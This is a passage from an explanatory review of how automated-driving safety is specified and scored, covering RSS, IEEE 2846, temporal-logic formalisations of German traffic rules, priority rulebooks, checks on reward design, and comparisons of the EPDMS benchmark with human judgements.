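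This makes RSS far more practical, but the guarantee now depends on the car's judgement of its surroundings. If the car mistakes ice for wet tarmac, it will rely on a proof that assumes the wrong road conditions. Koopman and colleagues say that the uncertainty remains and that they have only moved it to where engineers can deal with it more easily. Sensor errors also leave some uncertainty, since a run of bad measurements is always possible. The researchers left the mathematics of switching between sets for later work.

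Other extensions try to make RSS cover more situations, but they sometimes worsen traffic flow. *eRSS-RAMP* says that an earlier version, RSS+, addresses some potentially dangerous situations but may make cars overcautious.

Mobileye's follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), deals with drivers who don't follow the rules. It proposes a variant of RSS for human-driven cars that brakes gently when the driver gets too close to something. If every car had this, RSS's assumption that others behave properly would be much closer to the truth. But drivers who wanted full control could switch it off, and they may well be the ones it would help most.

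### Harm without blame

A car can also follow every RSS rule and still contribute to a crash. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, showed this with deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions. RSS calculates a car's duties towards each other vehicle separately and does not cover collisions between two other vehicles. This keeps the calculations fast and free of contradictions. But a car that brakes repeatedly for no good reason may make the car behind do the same, until a third car runs into the second. Their formal version of the rules permits a car to bring about such an accident even when it could easily avoid doing so.

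The result shows only that RSS permits this behavior. A car using RSS might not drive this way, because its planner would normally have other reasons to drive smoothly. Mobileye could also point out, correctly, that the third car must have been following too closely, since cars at a safe distance can cope with braking ahead. But many human drivers follow too closely, and a careful driver allows for this.

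An automated car may brake hard for an object that isn't there. Under the formula, it can be blameless as long as it brakes no harder than *B*, and the driver who hits it from behind is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that such false alarms are dangerous at high speed, but treat them as a sensing problem.

Pedestrians are a more troubling case. In one example in the 2017 paper, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red signal while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible. Many drivers would slow down anyway if the pedestrian were a small child. An engineer could add this to RSS by giving children a different priority or a higher assumed speed, but the five rules don't require it.

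Turning the rules into logic also revealed gaps in them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that if everyone only gives way, traffic stops, so the third rule needs an added duty to let somebody go. Their first version of this rule had the strange consequence that a car sliding helplessly into a junction would be obliged to make everyone else give way to it. They considered the fourth and fifth rules too vague to put into their logic.

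### IEEE 2846

IEEE 2846 is the nearest thing to an industry standard based on these ideas. IEEE, an engineering association, approved it in March 2022 and published it that April. IEEE (2022) describes it as a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behavior of other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model. One such assumption in RSS is how hard the car ahead might brake.

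The standard does not require RSS. It is meant to be technology-neutral, and a companion paper applies it to several safety models. It does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE's working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A second document, IEEE 3321, gives developers guidance on choosing values for the assumptions and testing whether those values are suitable.

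The 2022 standard is still active. An amendment, 2846a, adds more scenarios and types of road user. According to IEEE (2026), the approved draft was on sale in May 2026, the formal version was due that summer, and the working group planned to consider new projects at a July workshop.

IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, and IEEE's pages on 2846 list no regulator that requires either the standard or RSS. IEEE has therefore not set the numbers on behalf of regulators, who would set them under the 2017 proposal. Two companies could both follow the standard while one assumes that the car ahead will brake at no more than 6 m/s² and the other assumes a limit of 8 m/s². In the example at 20 m/s, the first company's cars would follow at 35 metres and the second's at 43 metres.

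## Writing traffic law as formulas and ranking the rules

German traffic law also requires a safe following distance, but it gives no numbers. In the translation used by *SanDRA* (2025), section 4(1) of the Road Traffic Regulation (StVO) requires a gap that is generally large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. A court can apply this rule after a crash, but for a program to follow it while driving, someone must first decide how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, how quickly the car reacts and which cases the word "generally" excludes.

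### From a sentence to a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned a set of German motorway rules into formulas in temporal logic, which has operators for time such as "always" and "eventually". They first collected the legal sources: the StVO, an international convention on road traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They then rewrote each rule in exact but ordinary language, so that lawyers could check the interpretation before it was written as a formula. Finally, they chose the quantities that a program would have to measure and combined them into the formula.

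For section 4(1), "large enough" became a distance *d*:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

This is the RSS formula without the allowance for accelerating during the reaction time *t*, and with *b* as the hardest braking that the follower can manage. "Generally" became an exception for vehicles that cut in, after which the follower has three seconds to restore the gap. The whole rule, in words, is:

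always [(the other vehicle is ahead in the same lane) and not (it began to cut in during the past 3 seconds) → gap > *d*]

The arrow means "implies". With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking rates of 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the leader, two cars at 20 m/s need only 7 metres between them. The first RSS example required 43 metres at the same speed.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applies the same German clause to American recordings, using the three-second rule recommended in the United States. That rule requires a gap of 60 metres at 20 m/s. A driver who leaves 20 metres therefore obeys one version of section 4(1) and breaks the other, and the wording of the law doesn't determine which version is right.

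Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used the same steps for German junctions. Between them, the two papers had to put numbers on many vague ideas:

| Legal idea | What the formulas count |
|---|---|
| Braking abruptly for no reason | Slowing at more than 2 m/s² with no vehicle ahead |
| Impeding the flow of traffic | Driving at least 54 km/h below the permitted or suggested speed |
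| Congestion | Three or more vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Driving only slightly faster than the lane to the left | A difference of less than 20 km/h |
| Endangering another driver at a junction | Making that driver brake at 1 m/s² or more from within 15 metres, or being in their path within a second of their arrival |

### Scoring a speed trace

A true-or-false formula treats a car that is 1 km/h over the limit like one that is 50 km/h over. Signal temporal logic (STL) also has a measure of degree, called robustness. Basic STL statements have the form *p* ≥ 0, where *p* is computed from measurements. For a limit of 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, *p* is 8.3 − *v*, where *v* is the car's speed in m/s. The robustness of "always" is the lowest value of *p* over the period, because the rule is broken if *p* is negative at any moment. The robustness of "eventually" is the highest value,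 because *p* has to reach 0 or more only once. Negative robustness means the rule was violated.

Most traffic rules are "always" statements. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes dangerous situations instead of rules, and mainly uses "eventually" and "until".

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign, stops briefly and drives on:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
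|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

For "always at or below 8.3 m/s", the worst moment is the first, so the robustness is 8.3 − 9.0 = −0.7, which means the car exceeded the limit by 0.7 m/s. If a car counts as stationary at 0.1 m/s or less, the robustness of "eventually stationary" is 0.1 − 0.0 = 0.1, so the car satisfies this rule.

But the junction formula requires the car to stand still for three seconds, no more than a metre before the line. This puts one operator inside another, because the car must eventually be stationary throughout the next three seconds. A program takes the worst value in each three-second window, here −8.9, −4.9, −1.9 and −4.9, and keeps the best, which is −1.9, so the car fails. The legal description of the sign requires only that a driver stop and give way. Maierhofer and colleagues chose the three seconds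 themselves, and a police officer might well accept one second.

The −1.9 is also an odd description of the offence, because it is a speed and the car's mistake was to leave too soon. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard measures capture either the size of a violation or its duration. If two cars leave their lane by the same distance and only one returns, the usual measure of size scores them the same. Halder and colleagues add a weighted term for duration. They prefer this to averaging, which can hide a serious violation. One averaging measure, for example, combines a bad breach of −100 and a bare pass of 0.1 into a score of about −50.

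### How recorded drivers score

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway formulas on drone recordings of German traffic, each several seconds long and together covering more than 2,500 vehicles:

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limit | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| Not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.8% |
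| All the rules tested | 36.6% |

The failure rates for the individual rules add up to about 65%, and 63% of the vehicles broke at least one rule, so hardly any broke more than one. Rule-breaking was therefore common among ordinary drivers. The share would presumably be higher over a whole journey.

The safe-distance result is less surprising given that the formula requires much more than 7 metres when a car is closing in on a slower vehicle. A car at 35 m/s behind a truck at 25 m/s needs 42 metres, and a driver who plans to change lanes shortly may see no reason to leave that much.

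Three more rules, on stopping, reversing and keeping a lane free for emergency vehicles, had perfect scores because nobody in the recordings had occasion to break them. A formula of the form "if A, then B" counts as satisfied if A never happens. This also inflates compliance rates at junctions. About 90% of the vehicles recorded at two German junctions satisfied the stop-sign formula, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so the rate among those that did must have been lower. The vehicles that violated the formula rolled slowly over the line, or stopped on it or just beyond it.

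Maierhofer and colleagues also tested the junction formulas on simulated traffic, where about 18% of the vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. A true-or-false formula can't distinguish a vehicle that stops slightly too late from one that drives through a red light without stopping.

### What the formulas leave out

The junction formulas do not cover pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trains or signals from police officers, and they assume that the car has a clear view. These are large gaps, because drivers most often have to deal with pedestrians and cyclists at junctions. Maierhofer and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and list pedestrians and cyclists as future work.

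*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) covers German dual carriageways. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describe a collaboration with a carmaker and a law firm that produced formulas for 111 motorway rules. Because many legal terms are vague, that team wrote one version of each rule to detect only clear compliance and another to detect only clear violations. For the following distance at 20 m/s, a team could decide that 60 metres clearly complies, that less than 7 metres clearly does not, and that anything in between needs human judgement. This reflects the vagueness of the law better than a single threshold, but a planner still has to choose a distance. The cautious choice is to aim for clear compliance, which takes up more room on the road.

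Manas and colleagues describe encoding a whole traffic code as arduous, which is why researchers usually start with a small part of it. Language models could speed this up. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts have derived from the solid white line. They asked the model to translate each rule into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and checked the results by hand.

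The model translated 12 of the 20 rules correctly with 19 worked examples in the prompt. It got 11 right when the rules were in a simplified form of English. It did best, with 15 correct, when it was given no examples and was instructed to work out who must do what, describe the scene in full and then write the code. With only 20 rules, the lead of three over the prompt with 19 examples could be due to chance.

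The errors matter more than the ranking. GPT-4.1 wrote conditions such as "safe distance" without giving a distance in metres. It turned "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. It also did not reliably establish which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. Newer models would probably make fewer logical mistakes, but they still couldn't extract a distance from a sentence that doesn't state one. *SanDRA*, which describes a driving system whose decisions come from a language model, therefore checks those decisions against rules that people have already written as formulas, rather than relying on the model to interpret the law from its prompt.

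One of the 20 rules allows a driver to cross the solid line "only in exceptional cases". None of the others mentions a delivery truck. The closest one forbids crossing the line to overtake a vehicle that has stopped for oncoming traffic before turning left. An engineer who wants the car to pass the truck must decide whether unloading counts as an exceptional case.

### Rulebooks

Even a complete set of formulas can be impossible to obey, because rules conflict, as they do behind the stopped truck. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv, proposed a way to choose which rule to break.

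In a rulebook, a rule is a function *r* that gives every possible outcome *x* a number *r*(*x*) for how badly *x* violates the rule. Zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, not just the car's own trajectory. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that a rule can also measure comfort, efficiency or a user's preference, so it need not come from the law.

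Censi and colleagues measure violations with particular care because they expect that the car will sometimes have to break rules. If a speed rule scores 1 for any excess, a car that is already speeding can't lower its score by slowing down. A better rule counts the seconds spent above the limit, or multiplies them by the greatest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash will at least brake.

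The rulebook also ranks the rules, but the ranking can be incomplete. In examples from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), avoiding collisions has strict priority over using turn signals correctly, while protecting property and protecting animals may not be ranked against each other. Rules can also have equal rank, in which case engineers may combine them into a weighted sum.

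These priorities rank the outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y*, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less. If neither outcome is at least as good as the other, they are unranked and the car may choose either. If the rules follow a single order from highest to lowest priority, the outcomes are ranked lexicographically, which is similar to alphabetical order. The better outcome is the one that does better on the highest-priority rule where the two differ.

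### The stopped truck, rule by rule

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with four ways to deal with an obstacle in the lane. Suppose the obstacle is the truck, parked close enough to the kerb for a car to squeeze past. A 1 in the table marks a violation.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the truck | Crosses the line | Too close to the truck | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stays behind | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
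| *b*: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Short |
| *c*: crosses the line and passes | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longer |
| *d*: swings out further | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Their first rulebook gives blockage the highest priority and path length the lowest. The rules on crossing the line and on clearance lie between them, unranked against each other. All three ways of passing rank above *a* because avoiding a blockage has the highest priority. Trajectory *c* ranks above *d* because it is shorter and otherwise equal. But *b* is unranked against both *c* and *d*, because *b* comes too close to the truck while *c* and *d* cross the line, and the rulebook doesn't specify which violation is worse.

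Adding one priority between the two rules determines which path the car takes. If the line matters more than clearance, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car squeezes past. If clearance matters more, the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the line. Planning tests for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, produced the same change of path.

Suppose the truck fills the lane, so that *b* would hit it. Under either version, the car immediately chooses *c*, even if the truck is about to leave. Ranking the line rule above the blockage rule makes the car wait, but for as long as the truck stays. Leaving the two rules unranked permits both choices without favoring either. No ordering of these four rules makes the car wait for a while and then cross the line.

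The remedy is to change what the rules measure. Here is an invented rulebook for the truck, from highest priority to lowest:

1. Keep the RSS distance from oncoming traffic (violation: metres short of 56, the figure from the earlier head-on example).
2. Avoid long delays (violation: expected seconds of delay beyond 60).
3. Do not cross a solid line (violation: 1 for crossing).
4. Avoid delay (violation: expected seconds).

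Each list in the next table gives the four violations in that order.

| Situation | If the car waits | If it crosses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck will leave in 40 s, road clear | 0, 0, 0, 40 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | Wait |
| Truck will leave in 300 s, road clear | 0, 240, 0, 300 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | Cross |
| Truck will leave in 300 s, oncoming car would come within 40 m | 0, 240, 0, 300 | 16, 0, 1, 0 | Wait |

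The car now waits behind a vehicle that stops briefly, passes one that stops for longer, and gives way to oncoming traffic. Someone still had to choose the 60-second threshold. The car waits if the expected delay is 59 seconds and passes if it is 61, but nobody can predict a delivery driver's return that precisely. The second priority is also a decision to break the law in places like California, although a rulebook makes that decision easy to find.

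### Priorities and prices

The invented reward −*d* − 60*c* − 10,000*p* led to much the same choices for the truck as the rulebook, but the two methods differ when the delay is long. Even at the blind bend, with its 3% risk of collision, a car using the reward will cross once it expects to wait more than six minutes. Under the rulebook, no delay can justify coming too close to an oncoming car.

Strict ranking can also make the car too cautious. If the top rule measured the probability of a collision directly, crossing an empty road might carry a risk of one in ten thousand, and waiting might carry slightly less. The car would then wait for hours, because any difference on the top rule outweighs all the rules below it. The 56-metre threshold prevents this by treating every larger gap as full compliance.

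Weights also have practical disadvantages. Halder and colleagues describe them as highly dependent on the scenario and easy to misinterpret, and engineers often have to convert quantities such as metres and seconds to a common scale first. A strict order avoids this tuning, but rules of equal rank still need weights. In one test by Censi and colleagues, a car had to change lanes around a stationary vehicle near a junction. The car's path depended on the constant the researchers used to combine a rule against late lane changes with a rule against sharp turning.

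### Blame before harm

Censi and colleagues also use priorities to settle questions of fault. In one test, they fed the planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and the other in the opposite lane. Both were moving slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 9.5 m/s. The researchers limited the car's braking to 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time.

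Each collision was measured by the car's speed on impact. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against traffic, even though the impact was faster.

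The obvious ethical objection is that this order puts blame ahead of injury, which suits a company worried about lawsuits better than it suits people on the road. The speed of the impact hurts the people in the vehicles, including the car's own passengers, whoever is at fault. Because the order is strict, a light scrape that is the car's fault counts as worse than a fatal crash that is not.

Still, the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong, and swerving would make that person suffer for somebody else's mistake. People may reasonably refuse to share the road with cars that might swerve into them as the softer target. These are reasons to give fault some influence, but not absolute priority. A rulebook could rank avoiding serious injury to anyone first and use fault only to choose between collisions of similar severity. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations,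 not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability, after an informed public debate.

They also write that the example fully captures responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). It captures the idea of blame, but most of RSS is about the distances and responses that keep a car out of such situations.

### Finding the least bad trajectory

The standard way to plan with strictly ranked rules is to minimize violations one rule at a time. The planner first finds the smallest violation of the top rule, then minimizes violation of the second rule among the trajectories that achieve it, and so on down the list. Halder and colleagues point out that each step adds a constraint to the next, so the full calculation takes a lot of computation. NuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, would be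 needed for full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore.

The method is also too sensitive to small differences on the higher-priority rule. Suppose one trajectory has violations of 3.005 on that rule and 100 on the next, and another has 3.006 and 2. The method ranks the first one higher because of a 0.001 difference that could easily be measurement noise, despite the difference of 98 on the other rule.

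Halder and colleagues solve both problems by sorting violations into bands. For example, exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h might fall into the same band, with 10 km/h in a higher one. Small differences then no longer decide the outcome, and the planner can pack all the bands into one number. Their running example is a broken-down vehicle in the lane, with avoiding collisions first, progress second and staying in the lane third. Collision has bands 0 and 1, progress 0 to 6, and lane-keeping 0 to 3. Giving each rule its own block of binary digits amounts to computing 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane:

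| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keeps to its lane, with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The car chooses the option with the lowest total, so it passes and returns. The total is a weighted sum, but lower priorities can never outweigh a higher one. The worst possible progress and lane-keeping together add only 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision. Without a limit on the size of each violation, no fixed weights could guarantee this.

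When two trajectories fall in the same band for a higher-priority rule, the planner chooses between them using the lower-priority rules, so it may pick the one that violates the higher-priority rule slightly more. It also treats two nearly equal violations as different if a band boundary falls between them. Engineers can place the boundaries where the severity really changes, but they again have to choose numbers that the law doesn't specify.

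Halder and colleagues treat deliberate rule-breaking as a last resort. Their system first looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule, and may then try to repair one that doesn't. If these steps fail, it looks for the trajectory with the smallest violation. The researchers recommend that a remote safety operator or an automatic check approve this trajectory. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

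### When a rule is missing

A planner can only minimize violations of rules that someone has written, and the invented rulebook for the truck is missing one. Under one of the court-derived rules in the test by Zin and colleagues, a pedestrian crossing a road with a solid line may trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. A car going around the truck comes from that direction. The rulebook covers oncoming cars but not a pedestrian who has looked only the other way. All three translation methods also got this rule wrong.

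Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every preference in a rulebook: ranking two rules that were unranked, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook, and manufacturers could add detail without contradicting it. But a missing rule that protects pedestrians belongs near the top, where the proof doesn't apply. Inserting it there can reverse correct decisions made under the old rulebook, so engineers have to retest those decisions.

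Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* that every specification of driving behavior rests on assumptions and trade-offs, and that developers should record them. In their example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. Developers may assume that an adult outside the marked area will wait for the car, but a child might believe they have right of way there too. Passengers might want the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians want it to slow down early. The method links each required manoeuvre to its legal source and the assumptions behind it, in a form that software can check for contradictions. The researchers applied it to two scenarios and found that writing the assumptions down made gaps in the specification easier to spot. Two scenarios are thin evidence, but recording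 assumptions takes little effort compared with dealing with the same gap once the car is on the road.

Assuming a fixed order of priority may be a mistake. Chang and colleagues sort their rules into groups, such as passenger comfort and being predictable to others, and let the order of the groups change with the driving context. A car could then treat a solid line differently beside a stopped truck than on a blind bend, but someone has to write rules for recognising the context.

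## Hand-written scores and rules tested against human judgement

A precise score or rulebook can still rank trajectories in an order that few people would accept. Some of these errors are obvious without a survey. For example, a reward is wrong if it scores a car that crashes halfway through its trip above one that stays parked. Subtler errors show up only when researchers compare the score or rules with people's choices. In the comparisons described here, agreement ranges from 41% to about 86%.

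### Eight checks for a reward

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a hand-written reward. A reward that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning sign. The team applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of these closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
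|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as staying near the lane center, instead of for results | 13 of 19 clearly had such terms |
| 2. Order of preference | A clearly worse drive scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained cars exploit the reward, for example by circling to collect points for progress | None blatant |
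| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores something that matters | All 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | The reward counts the same result twice | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained car drove well | All 8 whose designers described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The publication omits details such as when a drive ends | 9 of 10 |

The seventh result may explain the fourth. Designers who keep adjusting a reward will notice if the car drives in circles and correct the formula. But they are fitting the reward to one simulator and one learning program, and nobody knows how well it will work with others.

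The failures on the second check are the most surprising. One reward gives the car a point for every metre of progress and 0.05 points for every km/h of speed it gains. It subtracts 2 points if the car ends up entirely in another lane. For a crash that does the greatest possible damage, it subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car earns back by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway scores about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

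### One crash every 110 metres

Two of the nine rewards did score the crash below staying parked, so Knox and colleagues worked out how much risk each would accept. One is a reward that Isele and colleagues used to train a simulated car to cross junctions. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. If a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and the time limit is 20 seconds, the scores are:

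- crossing successfully: 1 − (20 × 0.01) = 0.8
- waiting until time runs out: −(100 × 0.01) = −1
- crashing halfway across: −10 − (10 × 0.01) = −10.1

Let *p* be the probability of crossing successfully. Setting off earns 0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) on average, which equals the −1 for waiting when *p* is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Setting off therefore earns more than waiting even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is a collision every 110 metres.

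The other reward allows a collision every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes roughly once every 2,000 kilometres. For the junction reward to meet even this standard, one crash would have to outweigh 100,000 successful crossings. Each crossing scores 1.8 points more than waiting, so the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

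These figures depend on assumed trip lengths and times, but no reasonable change to those assumptions would close the gap. A better defence of the rewards is that they were for training in simulators, where a huge penalty can teach an unskilled car never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a competent policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves.

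They also suggest expressing every part of the reward in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which prices a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. This gives engineers a basis for setting the collision penalty that comparisons of short clips can't supply. Other parts of a reward are harder to price. If a taxi earns points for the share of the route it covers, always stopping halfway scores the same as completing half its trips and cancelling the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

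Most of the checks work on learned rewards too, because they need only the scores and not the method that produced them.

### How EPDMS scores a trajectory

Researchers use EPDMS, the main score in the NAVSIM benchmark, to rank planners, and some use it or the earlier PDMS to train them. It covers a trajectory of about four seconds and combines nine measures, each between 0 and 1:

EPDMS = (collisions × drivable area × direction × traffic lights) × weighted average of (time to collision, progress, lane keeping, two measures of comfort)

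The first four multiply the rest, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Among the other five, a high value on one can make up for a low value on another.

The progress term is min(1, *d*/*D*), where *d* is the distance the trajectory covers along the route and *D* is the distance the rule-based planner PDM-Closed would cover. The benchmark ignores the ratio if *D* is under 5 metres. The lane-keeping term is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for more than two seconds, and 1 otherwise.

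Suppose a parked van sticks out into the lane and, for simplicity, the five averaged measures have equal weight. Trajectory A moves 60 centimetres to the side for 2.5 seconds and covers 95% of the reference distance. Trajectory B stays in the middle of the lane, slows down behind the van and covers 50%. Both trajectories are perfect in every other respect.

| Trajectory | Progress | Lane keeping | EPDMS |
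|---|---|---|---|
| A: moves aside for 2.5 s | 0.95 | 0 | 0.79 |
| B: slows behind the van | 0.50 | 1 | 0.90 |
| A, but back within 2 s | 0.95 | 1 | 0.99 |

A difference of half a second determines whether A scores much worse or much better than B, and the formula does not account for how the van affects what counts as sensible driving.

EPDMS ranks a parked car above a crash, but it has the same problem with risk as the junction reward. With equal weights, a car that never moves scores 0.8, because it loses only the points for progress. A planner that drives perfectly except for an at-fault crash in one scene out of five also averages 0.8. Comparisons of planners by EPDMS therefore need separate collision figures.

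The trained operators who drove the recorded routes also fall short of a perfect score. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that their drives average 0.92 on the training scenes and 0.90 on the test scenes. They score essentially 1.00 on collisions, but only 0.87 to 0.90 on progress and lane keeping. A planner could therefore outscore them by keeping closer to the lane center and by not slowing down where they did, even if slowing down was wiser.

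### 1,166 contested pairs

Song and colleagues suspected that the lane-keeping and progress terms were penalising good judgement. They searched NAVSIM for scenes where the human drive scored unusually low on either term, and paired each drive with an artificial trajectory from a fixed library. In 663 of the test pairs, one trajectory strayed from the lane centre and made good progress, while the other kept to its lane and made less progress. In the remaining 503, the trajectories differed only in progress, and the human drove more slowly.

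An annotator chose the better trajectory in each pair. EPDMS gave that trajectory the higher score only 41.4% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5, shown the scene and asked to choose, agreed with the annotator 55.2% of the time. DriveCritic, a smaller vision-language model (one that takes images and text) trained on similar pairs, agreed 76.0% of the time.

Song and colleagues chose the pairs from scenes where they already doubted EPDMS, so the 41.4% doesn't measure how often it is wrong in ordinary driving. In the 503 progress-only pairs, EPDMS has to rank the faster trajectory higher, so it could match the annotator only in the 199 pairs where the annotator also preferred the faster one. If EPDMS agreed with people on 95% of ordinary pairs, and one pair in ten was contested like these, its overall agreement would be about 90%.

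The human labels are also weak evidence, because the main author labelled the entire test set and nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed. The author discarded pairs that were too ambiguous and refined the guideline along the way. They chose the human-driven trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always picking the human would have scored 78%, slightly more than the trained model. The model isn't told which trajectory is human, but it could have learned to recognise human driving, especially since the human drive was labelled correct in every lane-keeping pair used for training. The model also changed its answer in 18% of the test pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories.

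GPT-5 labelled the progress-only training pairs. With instructions condensed from the annotation guideline, it matched the annotator on 82% of the corresponding test pairs. This can't be compared directly with its 55.2% result, which covers both kinds of pair, but it suggests part of what the model lacked was the annotator's criteria, which people can write down even if they are hard to turn into a formula.

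### Deciding which rules apply

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, keep the written measures but have a vision-language model decide which are relevant to the scene. Ordinary code then computes only those. In the parked-van example, dropping lane keeping gives A a score of 0.99 and B 0.88, which reverses their order.

DriveJudge was trained on human drives that had low rule-based scores. Annotators judged whether each drive was reasonable in its context, and labelled 15.3% of the dataset's 33,577 two-second samples unreasonable. They considered it reasonable for one driver to cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck, but unreasonable for another to stay in the oncoming lane too long. On held-out samples, DriveJudge scored a random reasonable drive above a random unreasonable one 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the rule-based EPDMS.

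For the training labels, the researchers marked a rule as irrelevant to a scene if annotators approved a drive that scored badly on it. This makes sense for lane keeping beside a stopped truck, but it also trains the model to disregard a rule wherever annotators excused breaking it. The hand-written rules still produce exact measurements, and the model determines whether they count. It can switch off any of the seven rules it controls, including the one on collisions, although its instructions say that collisions always matter.

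Sun and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA as most of the DriveCritic team did, also tested their method on the DriveCritic pairs. They first removed pairs that they considered ambiguous, such as a choice between creeping forward and standing still, which left 862 of the 1,166:

| Method | Agreement on the filtered pairs |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 56.5% |
| Distance from the human drive | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.3% |
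| DriveJudge | 82.8% |

The counts suggest that the filter removed the progress-only pairs in which the annotator had preferred the slower, human-driven trajectory. There were exactly 304 such pairs, and the filter removed 304. The second row of the table also supports this. Measuring distance from the human drive always selects the human, so its 70.5% is the share of remaining pairs in which the annotator chose the human. That is 608 of 862, which matches the number of lane-keeping pairs in which the annotator chose the human.

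If the filter did remove exactly those 304 pairs, the faster trajectory is the right answer in every remaining progress-only pair, and the filtered test would no longer measure whether an evaluator can tell when driving slowly is wise. Removing those pairs would also explain why EPDMS improved by 15 points without any change to its formula, since it was certain to get them wrong. DriveJudge's lead over DriveCritic may still be real, but the filtered test would be easier in this important respect.

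### A rulebook and a crowd

A rulebook did much better on a different set of judgements. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou et al., 2021) is a dataset of 92 driving scenarios with several possible trajectories in each. Groups of annotators compared the trajectories in pairs. In one pair, for example, eight people preferred the first trajectory and two the second. The Bradley–Terry model combines such votes into an overall preference for each pair.

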